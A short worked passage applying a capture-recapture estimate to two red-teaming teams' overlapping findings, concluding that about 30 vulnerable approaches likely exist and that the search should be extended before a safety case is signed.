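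20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

Together, the teams have found 26 vulnerable approaches, and both have probably missed about four more. A 10% limit allows at most 26 failures in 360 approaches at 95% confidence, so the system would just pass on the known failures but fail on the estimated total of about 30. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all vulnerable approaches are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A result this close to the limit is a good reason to extend the search before anyone signs the safety case.
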